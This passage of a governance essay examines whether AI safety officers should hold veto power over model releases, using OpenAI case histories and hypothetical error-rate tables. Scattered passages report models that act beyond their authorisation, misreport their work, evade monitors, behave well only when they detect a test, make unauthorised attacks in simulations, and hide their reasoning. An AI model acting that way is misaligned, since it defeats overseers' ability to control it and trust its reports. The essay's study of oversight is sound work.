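No safety officer at the six companies has final decision authority. At OpenAI, the Foundation's committee, which has no employees on it, holds the veto over releases. OpenAI's September proposal for training runs would give its head of safety a veto for the first time, but only over whether training continues, so the head of safety still could not block a release.

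## What has happened when safety staff objected

Safety staff who lack the authority to stop a release may still persuade executives to stop it. The public record of such attempts is short, and almost all of it comes from OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2024, people responsible for safety there repeatedly found that the company had gone ahead with a decision without them or before they were ready. In September 2026, however, the company cancelled a model after poor results in safety tests.

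### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major models before they reached users. Late that year Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Some of the answers came from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

Releases were supposed to require the board's approval, which on paper gave it the power to block them, but nobody submitted the Bing test for approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft released the new Bing to the public in February 2023. Ten days later it limited each conversation to five exchanges, after the chatbot had threatened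 some users and declared its love for a journalist.

OpenAI's directors learned of the missing approval by accident. An employee stopped one of them in the corridor after a six-hour board meeting and asked about it, according to the journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal. Neither Sam Altman, the chief executive, nor Greg Brockman, the president, had mentioned it in the meeting.

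Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian test had used any OpenAI model, then looked again and confirmed that it had. It said the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. A company rarely admits something like this if it isn't true, so it is fairly certain that the test began without the board's approval. It is much less clear who at either company knew that the approval was missing. OpenAI answered Kokotajlo and other critics only in general terms, saying that it was proud of its safety record.

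### The removal and return of Sam Altman

The Indian test was one of several episodes that made OpenAI's independent directors doubt what Altman told them. Hagey reported that Altman once assured the directors that the joint safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Later, according to Hagey, Altman told the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from the safety board's review. The company's top lawyer told Murati that he had not said this.

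In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Sutskever also jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Two years later he testified under oath that most of his evidence had come from Murati.

The directors had more power than any safety officer, because they could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 four of the six did so, stating that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Over the next three days more than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, since investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman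 returned within five days, and Toner, Sutskever and a third director, Tasha McCauley, left the board.

OpenAI gave its formal answer in March 2024. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the new board, concluded that the old board had removed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the old board had the authority to remove him but that his conduct did not require it. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for two days during the crisis, also said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In May, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly misinformed the board about the company's few formal safety processes, and that the directors therefore could not tell how well those processes worked.

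Toner and WilmerHale can both be right. The directors had stopped believing the person who would tell them about a dangerous model, even though they were not trying to stop a particular one. The testimony establishes that the memo existed and where it came from. The review is harder to assess because OpenAI published only a summary.

### GPT-4o and the end of Superalignment

GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024, was the first major model to go through the *Preparedness Framework*'s tests for catastrophic risk. In July, The Washington Post reported that the preparedness staff had to fit those tests into one week to meet the launch date, and that colleagues had sent invitations to the launch party before anyone knew the results. The staff could advise against the launch but not postpone it, and management kept to the date.

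The Wall Street Journal added in September that some of the testers had worked 20-hour days. Their first results, based on incomplete data, suggested that the model was safe enough to release. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, further analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs.

OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The safety report it published in August rated the model's persuasion risk as just inside "medium", which the framework allowed. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that it was not the best way to do them. Management left its advisers very little time, but it may not have overruled them, since neither newspaper reported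 a formal recommendation against the launch.

The day after the launch, Sutskever and Jan Leike, the other head of Superalignment, announced that they were leaving. Leike complained about resources and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years, but Fortune reported that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The team did research and had no say over launches or its own supply of computing power.

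Altman responded that Leike was right and that the company had much more to do. OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*. Leike knew firsthand what his team had asked for and received, and he complained under his own name. Sutskever's resignation is much weaker evidence of a dispute over safety, because he said as he left that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

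### The departures of 2026

Several senior people left OpenAI in the summer and autumn of 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, Josh Achiam and Chloé Bakalar. Achiam had led the Mission Alignment team until OpenAI disbanded it earlier in the year, and Bakalar was the head of ethics and reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist. Tom's Guide warns against assuming that they shared a motive, since nobody has produced evidence connecting their decisions. None of them is known to have raised an objection, so their departures do not show that OpenAI ignored them.

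David Robinson did explain himself. He had worked at OpenAI for more than three years, most recently as its Safety Transparency Lead. He wrote the company's safety reports, which let him see the evidence behind many launches but gave him no power over whether they went ahead.

In his October essay for *The Atlantic*, Robinson called the company's safety culture broken. His main charge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, is that OpenAI fixes problems after they appear instead of planning for them. He cited the break-in at Hugging Face and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He also argued that models may recognise an alignment test and behave well only while it lasts, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. If so, the reports he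 used to write could have described the tests accurately and still misled readers about the model.

Robinson wrote that he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible. By his account, staff who moved straight from one launch to the next had no time to argue for that change, which is a different failure from an executive rejecting a recommendation.

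Robinson is a named witness with unusually broad experience of OpenAI's launches. But he is criticizing a habit of mind, which outsiders can't check the way they could check a test result. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Engadget identifies a launch that he tried to stop or includes a reply from OpenAI. A month before the essay appeared, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had promised "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient". The company could also point out that it had cancelled a model five days before the essay.

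In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that the leading companies were doing too little about it. He objected to the whole enterprise, so an executive could not resolve his objection by delaying one model, as they might after a failed test.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. The model could carry out long, difficult tasks with less human help than earlier models. On 28 September the company said it would not release the model, and the Wall Street Journal called this a rare case of a major AI company cancelling a launch over safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026).

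The safety team had found that the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user, and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. It did worse on these measures than GPT-6 Astra, the model it was meant to improve on, but was better at persisting when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off, since a more persistent model may also be more likely to continue past a limit.

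In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for reporting its work. This failing was especially serious for OpenAI because its agents had repeatedly entered systems without permission that summer.

No published account names the person who decided to shelve the model. The concerns began with researchers during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), and Jain announced the result. OpenAI's safety staff only advise, so Altman or his delegate made the decision unless the board's safety committee intervened, which nobody has reported.

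Altman defended the decision the next day in an interview with CNBC. According to Reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν*, he said that the model was slightly worse on some safety evaluations, that no great danger was involved, and that OpenAI had held it back mainly out of caution. He did not describe an order from the committee or a disagreement with his staff. The most likely explanation is that the safety team reported poor results and management accepted them. If so, the staff got their way by persuading management, perhaps without much resistance.

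Jain's "bar" may have helped. If a company sets a pass mark before testing and a model falls short, executives who want to launch have to waive their own standard, which is more awkward than rejecting an opinion. OpenAI already had one such rule for an earlier stage. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra described a "blocking alignment evaluation" that a model had to go through before internal use. But a pass mark is weaker than a veto, because the executives who set it can usually lower it.

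OpenAI gave something up by scrapping the model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that OpenAI announced this a day before its annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He rejected the theory that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its model was, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. He gave the company credit, but thought it "incredibly worrying" that a private firm was making the decision at all.

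Shelving the model was a limited sacrifice, because OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and planned to build later versions on the shelved model's base. Management also had reasons to be careful besides its advisers' arguments. It had halted other work after the network escape of 20 September, a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in was under way, and executives from the leading AI companies were due to meet Trump the next day.

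### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI had treated GPT-6 Astra differently a few weeks earlier. In August it paused some work on the model because of its hacking ability. This was possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model's development for this reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, judged them sufficient and released the model in September with its most advanced cyber capabilities restricted.

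The results for GPT-6 Astra were mixed. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left them opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. But OpenAI found that the new model was better at controlling the reasoning it writes out, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI disclosed that the model had become harder to monitor and launched it anyway. It later held back another model that had become less obedient. Each choice is defensible, but the company decided for itself which setback mattered more.

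On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson noted that the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real.

Anthropic's closest equivalent is Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares OpenAI's limited launch in September with Anthropic's.

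| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testing found | Critical hacking ability; better alignment but weaker monitoring | More deception and more actions beyond its authorisation | Exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws |
| What the company did | Delayed it, then released it with limits | Cancelled the release | Gave access to selected organisations only |
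| Basis for the decision | *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards at "Critical" | A release "bar" for alignment | Apparently the judgement of Anthropic's leaders |
| Known dispute with safety staff | None | None | None |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had a veto that Jain lacked, but the 2025 policy listed cyber operations only as a capability to investigate and set no threshold for them. The restriction on Mythos therefore looks more like a choice by leaders who agreed with one another than a safety officer's refusal, which is consistent with what Stavros Gadinis told NPR. A limited release was also a smaller sacrifice than a cancellation, because large organisations could still use the model.

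### What outsiders do not see

These cases are a poor sample of what happens when safety staff object, because objections that managers accept are less likely to become public. If an engineer warns that a safeguard is weak and a manager delays the launch by two weeks to fix it, nobody outside the company is likely to hear about it, whereas the story may reach a newspaper if the manager refuses and the engineer resigns.

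Publicly known cases can overstate or understate how often management rejects safety objections. Suppose safety staff at several companies raise 100 serious objections, and management accepts 70 and rejects 30. If the public hears about 2 of the accepted objections and 6 of the rejected ones, the rejection rate among known cases is 75 per cent, rather than 30. If companies instead publicise 14 of the accepted objections, and only 2 of the employees whose objections were rejected speak publicly, the rate among known cases is 12.5 per cent.

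Both kinds of distortion have occurred at OpenAI. The company announced the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which made it look careful. Vox revealed in May 2024 that departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Others may have had similar complaints but signed. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company released former employees from the promise.

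People who leave also differ from those who stay. They may be the most worried, the most frustrated or the easiest for a competitor to hire, as when Leike joined Anthropic two weeks after resigning. Colleagues who stayed may have thought the risk was smaller, or that they could do more from inside. A former employee's honest account may therefore not represent what most of the safety staff believed.

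A delay that a company attributes to safety can have another cause. In July 2025 Altman indefinitely postponed the release of a downloadable OpenAI model, saying it needed more safety tests. Hours earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a strong rival, as The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* noted. OpenAI released its model about three weeks later and may have used the time for tests, improvements or both.

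The most useful missing evidence is whether OpenAI's safety committee has ever halted a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, would not tell O'Brien. Several halts would show that the committee's power works and that the public record is badly misleading. If there have been none, the executives may have brought it only safe models, or the committee may have been too deferential. OpenAI could help settle this, without describing the models, by publishing how often its advisers and committee opposed a launch and what happened next.

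The concentration of cases at OpenAI should be read with the same caution. OpenAI may have had more disputes than its rivals, but it has also received more press coverage, gone through a public boardroom crisis, and faced a lawsuit in which its executives testified under oath. A lack of reported disputes at xAI or Google DeepMind is not evidence that their safety staff get what they ask for.

### What advisers achieved without a veto

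Despite those gaps, the cases suggest when advice works. The staff who tested GPT-6.1 Astra could compare it with its predecessor on the same measures and show that it was worse. They had their results before the launch, and the company had another flagship model to sell in the meantime. The GPT-4o testers had a week before a fixed launch date, which OpenAI had set for the day before Google's annual conference. Leike and Robinson had a harder task than either group, because they wanted the company to change its priorities and could not prove their case with a single test.

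Resignations had modest effects. OpenAI dissolved Leike's team within days of his resignation. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign a non-disparagement agreement helped end the company's restrictions on criticism, which made it easier for later employees to speak out but gave them no power over a launch. The resignation threat that most clearly changed a decision at OpenAI came from the 700 employees who wanted Altman back. A handful of safety researchers cannot make a comparable threat because the company can operate without them.

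None of these cases clearly shows a chief executive who wanted to launch a model but deferred to a firm recommendation against it from the safety staff. GPT-6.1 Astra could be such a case, but only if Altman wanted to release it before he saw the results, and he has not said whether he did. Advice from safety staff has worked when management was already inclined to be careful, but its effect on a management determined to launch remains largely unknown.

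In November 2026, Business Standard relayed an Axios report that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were questioning whether their companies' most advanced internal models could ever be released safely. Axios's sources said some of these models had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them. Some researchers wanted to restrict access to the models, and others asked whether the companies should keep training more capable ones before they had better safety methods.

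## The case for and against giving a safety officer a veto

Advice from safety staff works best when executives already want to be careful, and some staff doubt that their executives do. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that employees who understood the most advanced internal models feared executives would put profit first. Several felt that executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were. A veto would settle such disagreements in advance, because executives could not release a model while the safety officer objected.

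Proposals for a safety veto are almost as old as safety frameworks. When OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, the blogger TheZvi complained in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that it treated decisions to proceed and decisions to halt the same way. He wanted the preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board each to have a veto over risky deployments and over training past a checkpoint. Another commentary, *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, proposed giving vetoes to the head of preparedness and the chair of the advisory group. It argued that if either saw an unacceptably high chance of catastrophe, the company should not go ahead just because the chief executive thought the model was safe.

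### Incentives, irreversible harm and preparation

A chief executive has strong reasons to launch, including revenue, impatient investors and the fear that a rival will launch first. An officer whose pay and promotion do not depend on launches can read the same test results without that pressure. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, similarly thinks that decisions a company cannot open to public debate should at minimum involve people who have no conflict of interest.

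This argument assumes the officer has no stake in the launch, but safety staff usually hold shares too. Unless the officer is paid differently, a veto would give power to someone with much the same incentives as everyone else.

Mistaken refusals are also usually easier to correct than mistaken releases, because a company can release a model later but cannot recall copies of weights it has published. Tom's Hardware reports that David Robinson, OpenAI's former safety transparency lead, argues that AI companies work with far less redundancy than the nuclear industry, although an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than any single meltdown. A veto is a simple form of redundancy, since two people have to make the same mistake before an unsafe model is released.

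A developer can withdraw or repair a model after release if it runs only on the developer's own servers, although that won't undo harm the model has already done. Delay can also do lasting harm. If a model could find flaws in hospital software, holding it back for three months would give attackers three more months to find those flaws first.

A veto may have most of its effect before anyone uses it. If a team planning an October launch knows that the safety officer can refuse, it has a reason to schedule testing by biologists for August. If the officer can only advise, the team can leave the tests until the last week, as happened with GPT-4o, and still keep its launch date. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) accordingly judges control less by the number of stops than by the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. It also argues that people ignore a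 warning if they know that no order will follow.

This is a plausible account of how teams would behave, but there is little evidence for it from AI companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that none of the theories they draw on shows that their proposals would work, and three of the four researchers work on tools for this kind of decision review. Preparation can also go wrong, because a team that knows which five tests the officer relies on may train its model to pass those five. TheZvi warned about this kind of box-ticking.

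Competition makes a veto harder to sustain if only one company has it. A rival without such an officer can launch first, and the directors of the company with the veto will soon question why they granted it. The pressure on the veto would then be greatest when executives most wanted to cut testing short.

### Objections to one person's refusal

One objection is that no single employee should be able to bind a whole company. Shareholders can replace directors, and directors can dismiss a chief executive, but an officer whose veto is final is accountable to no one. The officer could cost the company billions of dollars through bad judgement or a personal feud.

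The objection that a veto gives one employee too much power is a good reason to let the board overrule the safety officer, but it doesn't show that the chief executive should be able to. A chief executive is also one employee, and OpenAI's can already commit the company to a launch. A company can also reconsider a mistaken refusal, but it may be unable to reverse a mistaken release.

Officers may also be too cautious. If a model causes a disaster, people will ask why the officer didn't veto it, but few will blame the officer for delaying medical research. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing very sick patients. They would judge officials by how they made a decision rather than by its outcome, but they admit that this only reduces the problem.

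Some refusals will be wrong, because two models rarely differ only in safety. CBS News reported that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of OpenAI's bar for staying within its authorisation but was less prone to "laziness" than earlier models. An officer who looked only at the safety tests would miss that improvement. A company could limit the harm from mistaken refusals by making each one expire after 30 days unless the officer renewed it in writing with new reasons.

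A veto can also blur responsibility. Engineers may raise fewer doubts if they expect the officer to catch every problem, and after an accident the chief executive can say that the officer never objected. But a veto holder does not approve launches. The chief executive still approves them, and a record of who approved each release makes this harder to deny. Companies can also blur responsibility without a veto. The accountable officer in Anthropic's legislative proposal would have no power over releases but could take the blame for a launch they had opposed.

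The most practical objection is that staff may avoid the veto. A team could call a new model an update, offer it first to a few business customers, or keep it inside the company, where the veto might not apply. This can happen without anyone openly defying a rule. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India began without approval because nobody submitted it for review.

Staff can avoid an advisory review in the same ways, but a veto gives them more reason to, since a refusal would block the launch. It would help if the company set up its servers to alert the officer automatically to any new model version and hold it for two days before it reaches users. The officer would still depend on honest reporting about anything that happened outside those servers.

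### An example with error rates

Whether a veto does more good than harm depends on how often management and the officer make mistakes, and whether they make the same ones. In a hypothetical example, 10 per cent of finished models are unsafe, and management approves 40 per cent of these and 98 per cent of the safe ones. Of all finished models, 4 per cent are then unsafe but released (40 per cent of 10 per cent), and 1.8 per cent are safe but blocked (2 per cent of 90 per cent).

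The company then gives a veto to an independent officer, who passes 20 per cent of unsafe models and 90 per cent of safe ones. A model now has to get past both. If their mistakes are unrelated, 8 per cent of the unsafe models get through (20 per cent of 40 per cent), which is 0.8 per cent of all models. Of the safe models, 88.2 per cent get through, so blocked safe models rise to 10.6 per cent of all models.

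The veto prevents an unsafe release for 3.2 per cent of all models, but it blocks a safe release for another 8.8 per cent. It is worthwhile if releasing an unsafe model does more than about 2.8 times as much harm as blocking a safe one (8.8 divided by 3.2). If blocking a safe model means losing a month's sales and releasing an unsafe one could help someone start an epidemic, the veto is easily worth it.

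A veto is harder to justify if unsafe models are rare. If only 1 per cent of models were unsafe and both sides judged them as accurately as before, releasing an unsafe model would have to do about 30 times as much harm as blocking a safe one for a veto to be worthwhile. A veto is therefore easier to justify for a company's most capable models, which are more likely to be dangerous and could do more harm, than for a small update to an old model.

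The example also assumes that the officer is no more likely to approve an unsafe model that management wrongly approved than any other unsafe model. In practice both will often read the same test reports, and both may wrongly approve a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. If management would also have approved every unsafe model that the officer approves, unsafe releases fall only to 2 per cent of all models, and the break-even ratio rises from 2.8 to 4.4.

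If the officer misses every unsafe model that management misses, the veto stops no additional unsafe models, and the company still loses the benefit of any safe models the officer blocks. Such an officer would pass at least 40 per cent of unsafe models, rather than the 20 per cent in the example. An officer who sees different evidence from management may therefore be worth more than one who is slightly better at assessing the same evidence.

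### Whether a veto leads to weaker appointments

A reader who replied to *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* pointed out that a veto changes who gets the job. A chief executive might hire a brilliant sceptic as an adviser but prefer someone more agreeable for a post with the power to stop a launch. The company would be choosing between two different people rather than deciding whether to give one person more power. The reader argued that an adviser who spots problems and has to persuade others is better than a veto holder who spots none.

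This can be tested with the same invented numbers. In one case, a compliant officer has a veto and passes 80 per cent of unsafe models and 99 per cent of safe ones. In the other, the independent officer from the first example is only an adviser, and management follows half of that officer's objections to models it would otherwise release.

| Arrangement | Unsafe releases, as a share of all models | Blocked safe models, as a share of all models |
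|---|---|---|
| Management alone | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| Independent officer with a veto | 0.8% | 10.6% |
| Compliant officer with a veto | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Independent officer as adviser, heeded half the time | 2.4% | 6.2% |

The adviser prevents more unsafe releases than the compliant veto holder, so the objection can be right. But the adviser also blocks more than twice as many safe models, and is the better choice only if releasing an unsafe model does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. This is surely true when the risk is catastrophic.

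The comparison also depends on how often management acts on the adviser's objections. If it acted on fewer than a quarter of them, even the compliant veto holder would prevent more unsafe releases. Outsiders don't know the real figure at any frontier developer.

The independent officer with a veto still has by far the fewest unsafe releases of the four, so the objection mainly concerns who appoints the officer. If the chief executive does, there is a serious risk of a compliant officer, whereas independent directors would have less reason to want one. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave a veto to a co-founder, who was not a weak appointment but also ran the company's research.

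### What makes a veto real

Rosenbacke and colleagues want proof that someone has used a stop power or tested it under independent observation, or else an honest admission that neither has happened. A company could hold a drill in which the officer refuses a mock launch and outside observers time how long the model takes to stop. Before the drill could mean much, the company would need to settle seven things:

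- Scope. Mills found people at OpenAI and Anthropic debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, which a veto over public releases would not cover. Anthropic itself told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a supervisor stop large training runs and the use of agents outside a sandbox, as well as releases.
- Access to evidence. The officer needs raw test results and incident logs, not just a summary from the team that wants to launch. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Nobody can veto a danger they haven't recognised.
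- Appointment. Independent directors should choose the officer, preferably for a fixed term, so that the chief executive cannot pick someone who will never refuse.
- Protection from dismissal. Only the independent directors should be able to remove the officer, and they should have to give written reasons. The same rule should cover reorganisations, since a company can leave an officer in post and take away the department.
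- Pay. The officer should receive no bonus for a launch and hold few or no shares that rise with one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends similar protection for auditors, who should report directly to the board and have no incentives tied to developing or deploying models.
- Staff. The officer needs testers and a budget that product managers cannot cut. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a risk monitoring team that would estimate the danger at each major checkpoint, such as pretraining, post-training (the later stages of training) and internal deployment, and forecast it several steps ahead. A team like this could warn the officer before a launch date made refusal expensive.
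- A written record. The officer should put an objection in writing before the decision, and anyone who overrules it should sign their name and give a reason. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish a summary but keep the names of objectors confidential, so that junior staff can speak up without paying for it later.

Few companies' safety frameworks come close to giving a safety officer a veto. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found it unclear who has final decision or veto rights. They also scored twelve companies on having a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median score was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail.

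Companies that fall short have examples to copy. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20 per cent. The gap between these two scores was larger for governance than for any other part of the study, perhaps because companies can borrow governance rules from other industries, while parts of the science of measuring AI risk are still missing.

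Someone also has to check that the veto works as written. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that internal auditors could give a board a more accurate picture of risk and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. An auditor could tell the directors, for example, that three models had reached customers without the officer's review. But auditors can't replace a safety officer. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) acknowledges a common complaint from other industries that internal auditors intervene too late and side with the managers they are supposed to monitor.

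### Four ways to arrange the power

A company can give its safety officer a sole veto, require two approvals, leave the decision to a committee, or let only the board overrule the officer. The designs differ most in what happens when the officer says nothing and in who can release a model after a refusal.

| Design | If the officer says nothing | Who can release a model over a refusal | Main weakness |
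|---|---|---|---|
| Sole veto | The release goes ahead | Nobody, until the officer relents | One person's error can block a good model |
| Two-key approval | The release waits | Nobody, until both people approve | Either person can stall by doing nothing |
| Committee vote | The other members decide | A majority of the committee | Whoever chooses the members can influence the result |
| Veto with board override | The release goes ahead | The board, after notifying a regulator | A board loyal to the chief executive can overrule every refusal |

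A sole veto is the simplest of these arrangements and the most open to the objection that one employee should not be able to bind a company. The board can also usually revoke it.

Two-key approval, which Anthropic's 2025 policy used, protects better than a veto when the officer is absent, overworked or afraid to object, because the model cannot be released until the officer approves it. It takes more time, and it makes the officer partly responsible for every launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues would use two keys for decisions that nobody can undo, such as running a system that acts faster than people can respond. A company could likewise require two keys to publish a model's weights and use an ordinary veto for models on its own servers.

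A committee can reduce both kinds of error. If three officers as good as the independent one in the example voted separately, and a majority could block a model that management had passed, unsafe releases would fall to 0.4 per cent of all models and blocked safe models to 4.3 per cent. Both figures are lower than the single officer's because at least two members have to make the same mistake. Members of a real committee, however, read the same reports and discuss them before voting, so their mistakes will overlap. Each member can also avoid personal blame by attributing the decision to the group.

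Under TheZvi's proposal, any one of four bodies could stop a model without needing a majority to agree. If each wrongly refused 10 per cent of safe models, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would block about 34 per cent of safe models. TheZvi expected the bodies to use their vetoes sparingly and leave reasonable decisions to the leadership, so the real figure might be much lower.

A board override sends the dispute to the directors, who can legally bind the company. For example, the officer refuses a launch on Monday, the chief executive appeals, and the directors hear both of them on Thursday. If the directors decide to release the model, they record their names and reasons and notify a regulator ten days before the launch. The notice alerts officials to a launch that the safety officer opposed, which is the kind they would most want to examine.

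This design seems the best of the four for most releases. It meets the objection that one employee should not bind the company, and it lets the company overrule an over-cautious officer without giving the chief executive sole power to do so. But the notice is only a formality unless the regulator has some power to act on it. The European Commission could follow up with its own tests, whereas the American state laws would not let an official stop the launch just because the officer had objected. The veto would also become merely advisory if the board overruled every refusal.

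A law could require a board-level body to deal with these disputes. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes amending state corporate law to require every AI start-up to have an AI safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. The committee is modeled on a listed company's audit committee, which oversees the accounts and handles complaints about them.

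The committee would keep up with AI's risks, recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and hold management to the framework. Fan and Nguyen do not list refusing a release among its duties, so it would have less power than OpenAI's existing committee. They accept that the rule would cost start-ups money but think the danger justifies the expense.

Their suggestion for finding committee members is weaker. They would list candidates on the website of the National Venture Capital Association, which represents investors who profit when AI companies grow. A law written for start-ups might also leave out Google and Meta. The committee would be more useful if it appointed the safety officer and heard appeals against the officer's refusals, since its members would be independent of the chief executive and could understand the evidence.

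Rosenbacke and colleagues would put the power to stop a model outside the company. Developers would pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to place supervisors inside each company. The supervisors would have the same access as an employee and the right to halt a listed set of actions, and the chief executive could not dismiss them or cut their pay. But the arrangement would begin as a contract, and they admit that a company could withdraw from it when a stop threatened years of work. They think it would eventually need a law.

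### Stopping a release and ordering one

OpenAI's first framework shows how easily people confuse a veto with final decision authority, which also includes the power to approve a release. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) described the board's power as the ability to block a model that the company's leaders had deemed safe, which is a veto. But the framework let the board reverse the leaders' decisions in general, so in principle the board could also have released a model that the leaders wanted to hold back. TheZvi remarked that, in theory, whoever can overrule a decision really makes it.

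The argument from irreversible harm supports giving a safety officer a veto, not final authority over releases. It justifies making a model easier to block than to release, but gives no reason to let the officer launch a model that the chief executive considers too dangerous. The argument about preparation doesn't justify final authority either, because a team has as much reason to test early when the officer can only block a release as when the officer makes the final decision.

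Giving the officer final authority over launches, rather than only a veto, would weaken the argument from incentives. If the officer could order a launch, sales managers and investors would have a reason to lobby for one, and the board might start judging the officer on revenue. An officer who can only refuse a launch is easier to shield from commercial targets.

The error rates also favour a veto over letting the independent officer decide alone. If the officer had sole authority, management could no longer stop the dangerous models that the officer missed, so unsafe releases would rise from 0.8 to 2 per cent of all models. The share of safe models blocked would fall only from 10.6 to 9 per cent.

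One advantage of giving a safety officer final authority is that the public would know exactly whom to hold responsible. A company can get most of this benefit by naming the executive who approved each release and the officer who chose not to block it.

In practice, a veto can become a power to set conditions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already makes recommendations that range from approving a deployment to asking for more tests or stronger protections. An officer with a veto could make such requests binding by refusing to release a model until engineers added a particular safeguard. This is useful when the condition concerns safety, but the officer could also demand a different price, a different launch partner or a bigger department.

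Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Rome's tribunes could block government actions but could not govern. To limit a safety officer in the same way, a company would have to list the permitted grounds for a veto in advance, and the board would have to reject any veto made on other grounds.

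## What other industries show about self-regulation and the power to stop

No safety officer at a frontier developer has publicly vetoed a release, so the best evidence about veto power comes from older industries. Chemical companies and nuclear operators have tried regulating themselves, and European drug companies cannot sell a batch of medicine until a named employee certifies it.

How far these lessons apply to AI depends on five conditions: whether reliable tests for danger exist, whether small failures happen often enough for people to learn from them, whether the product stays the same after approval, whether an outside regulator can step in, and whether the people who approve a product hold a professional licence that they could lose.

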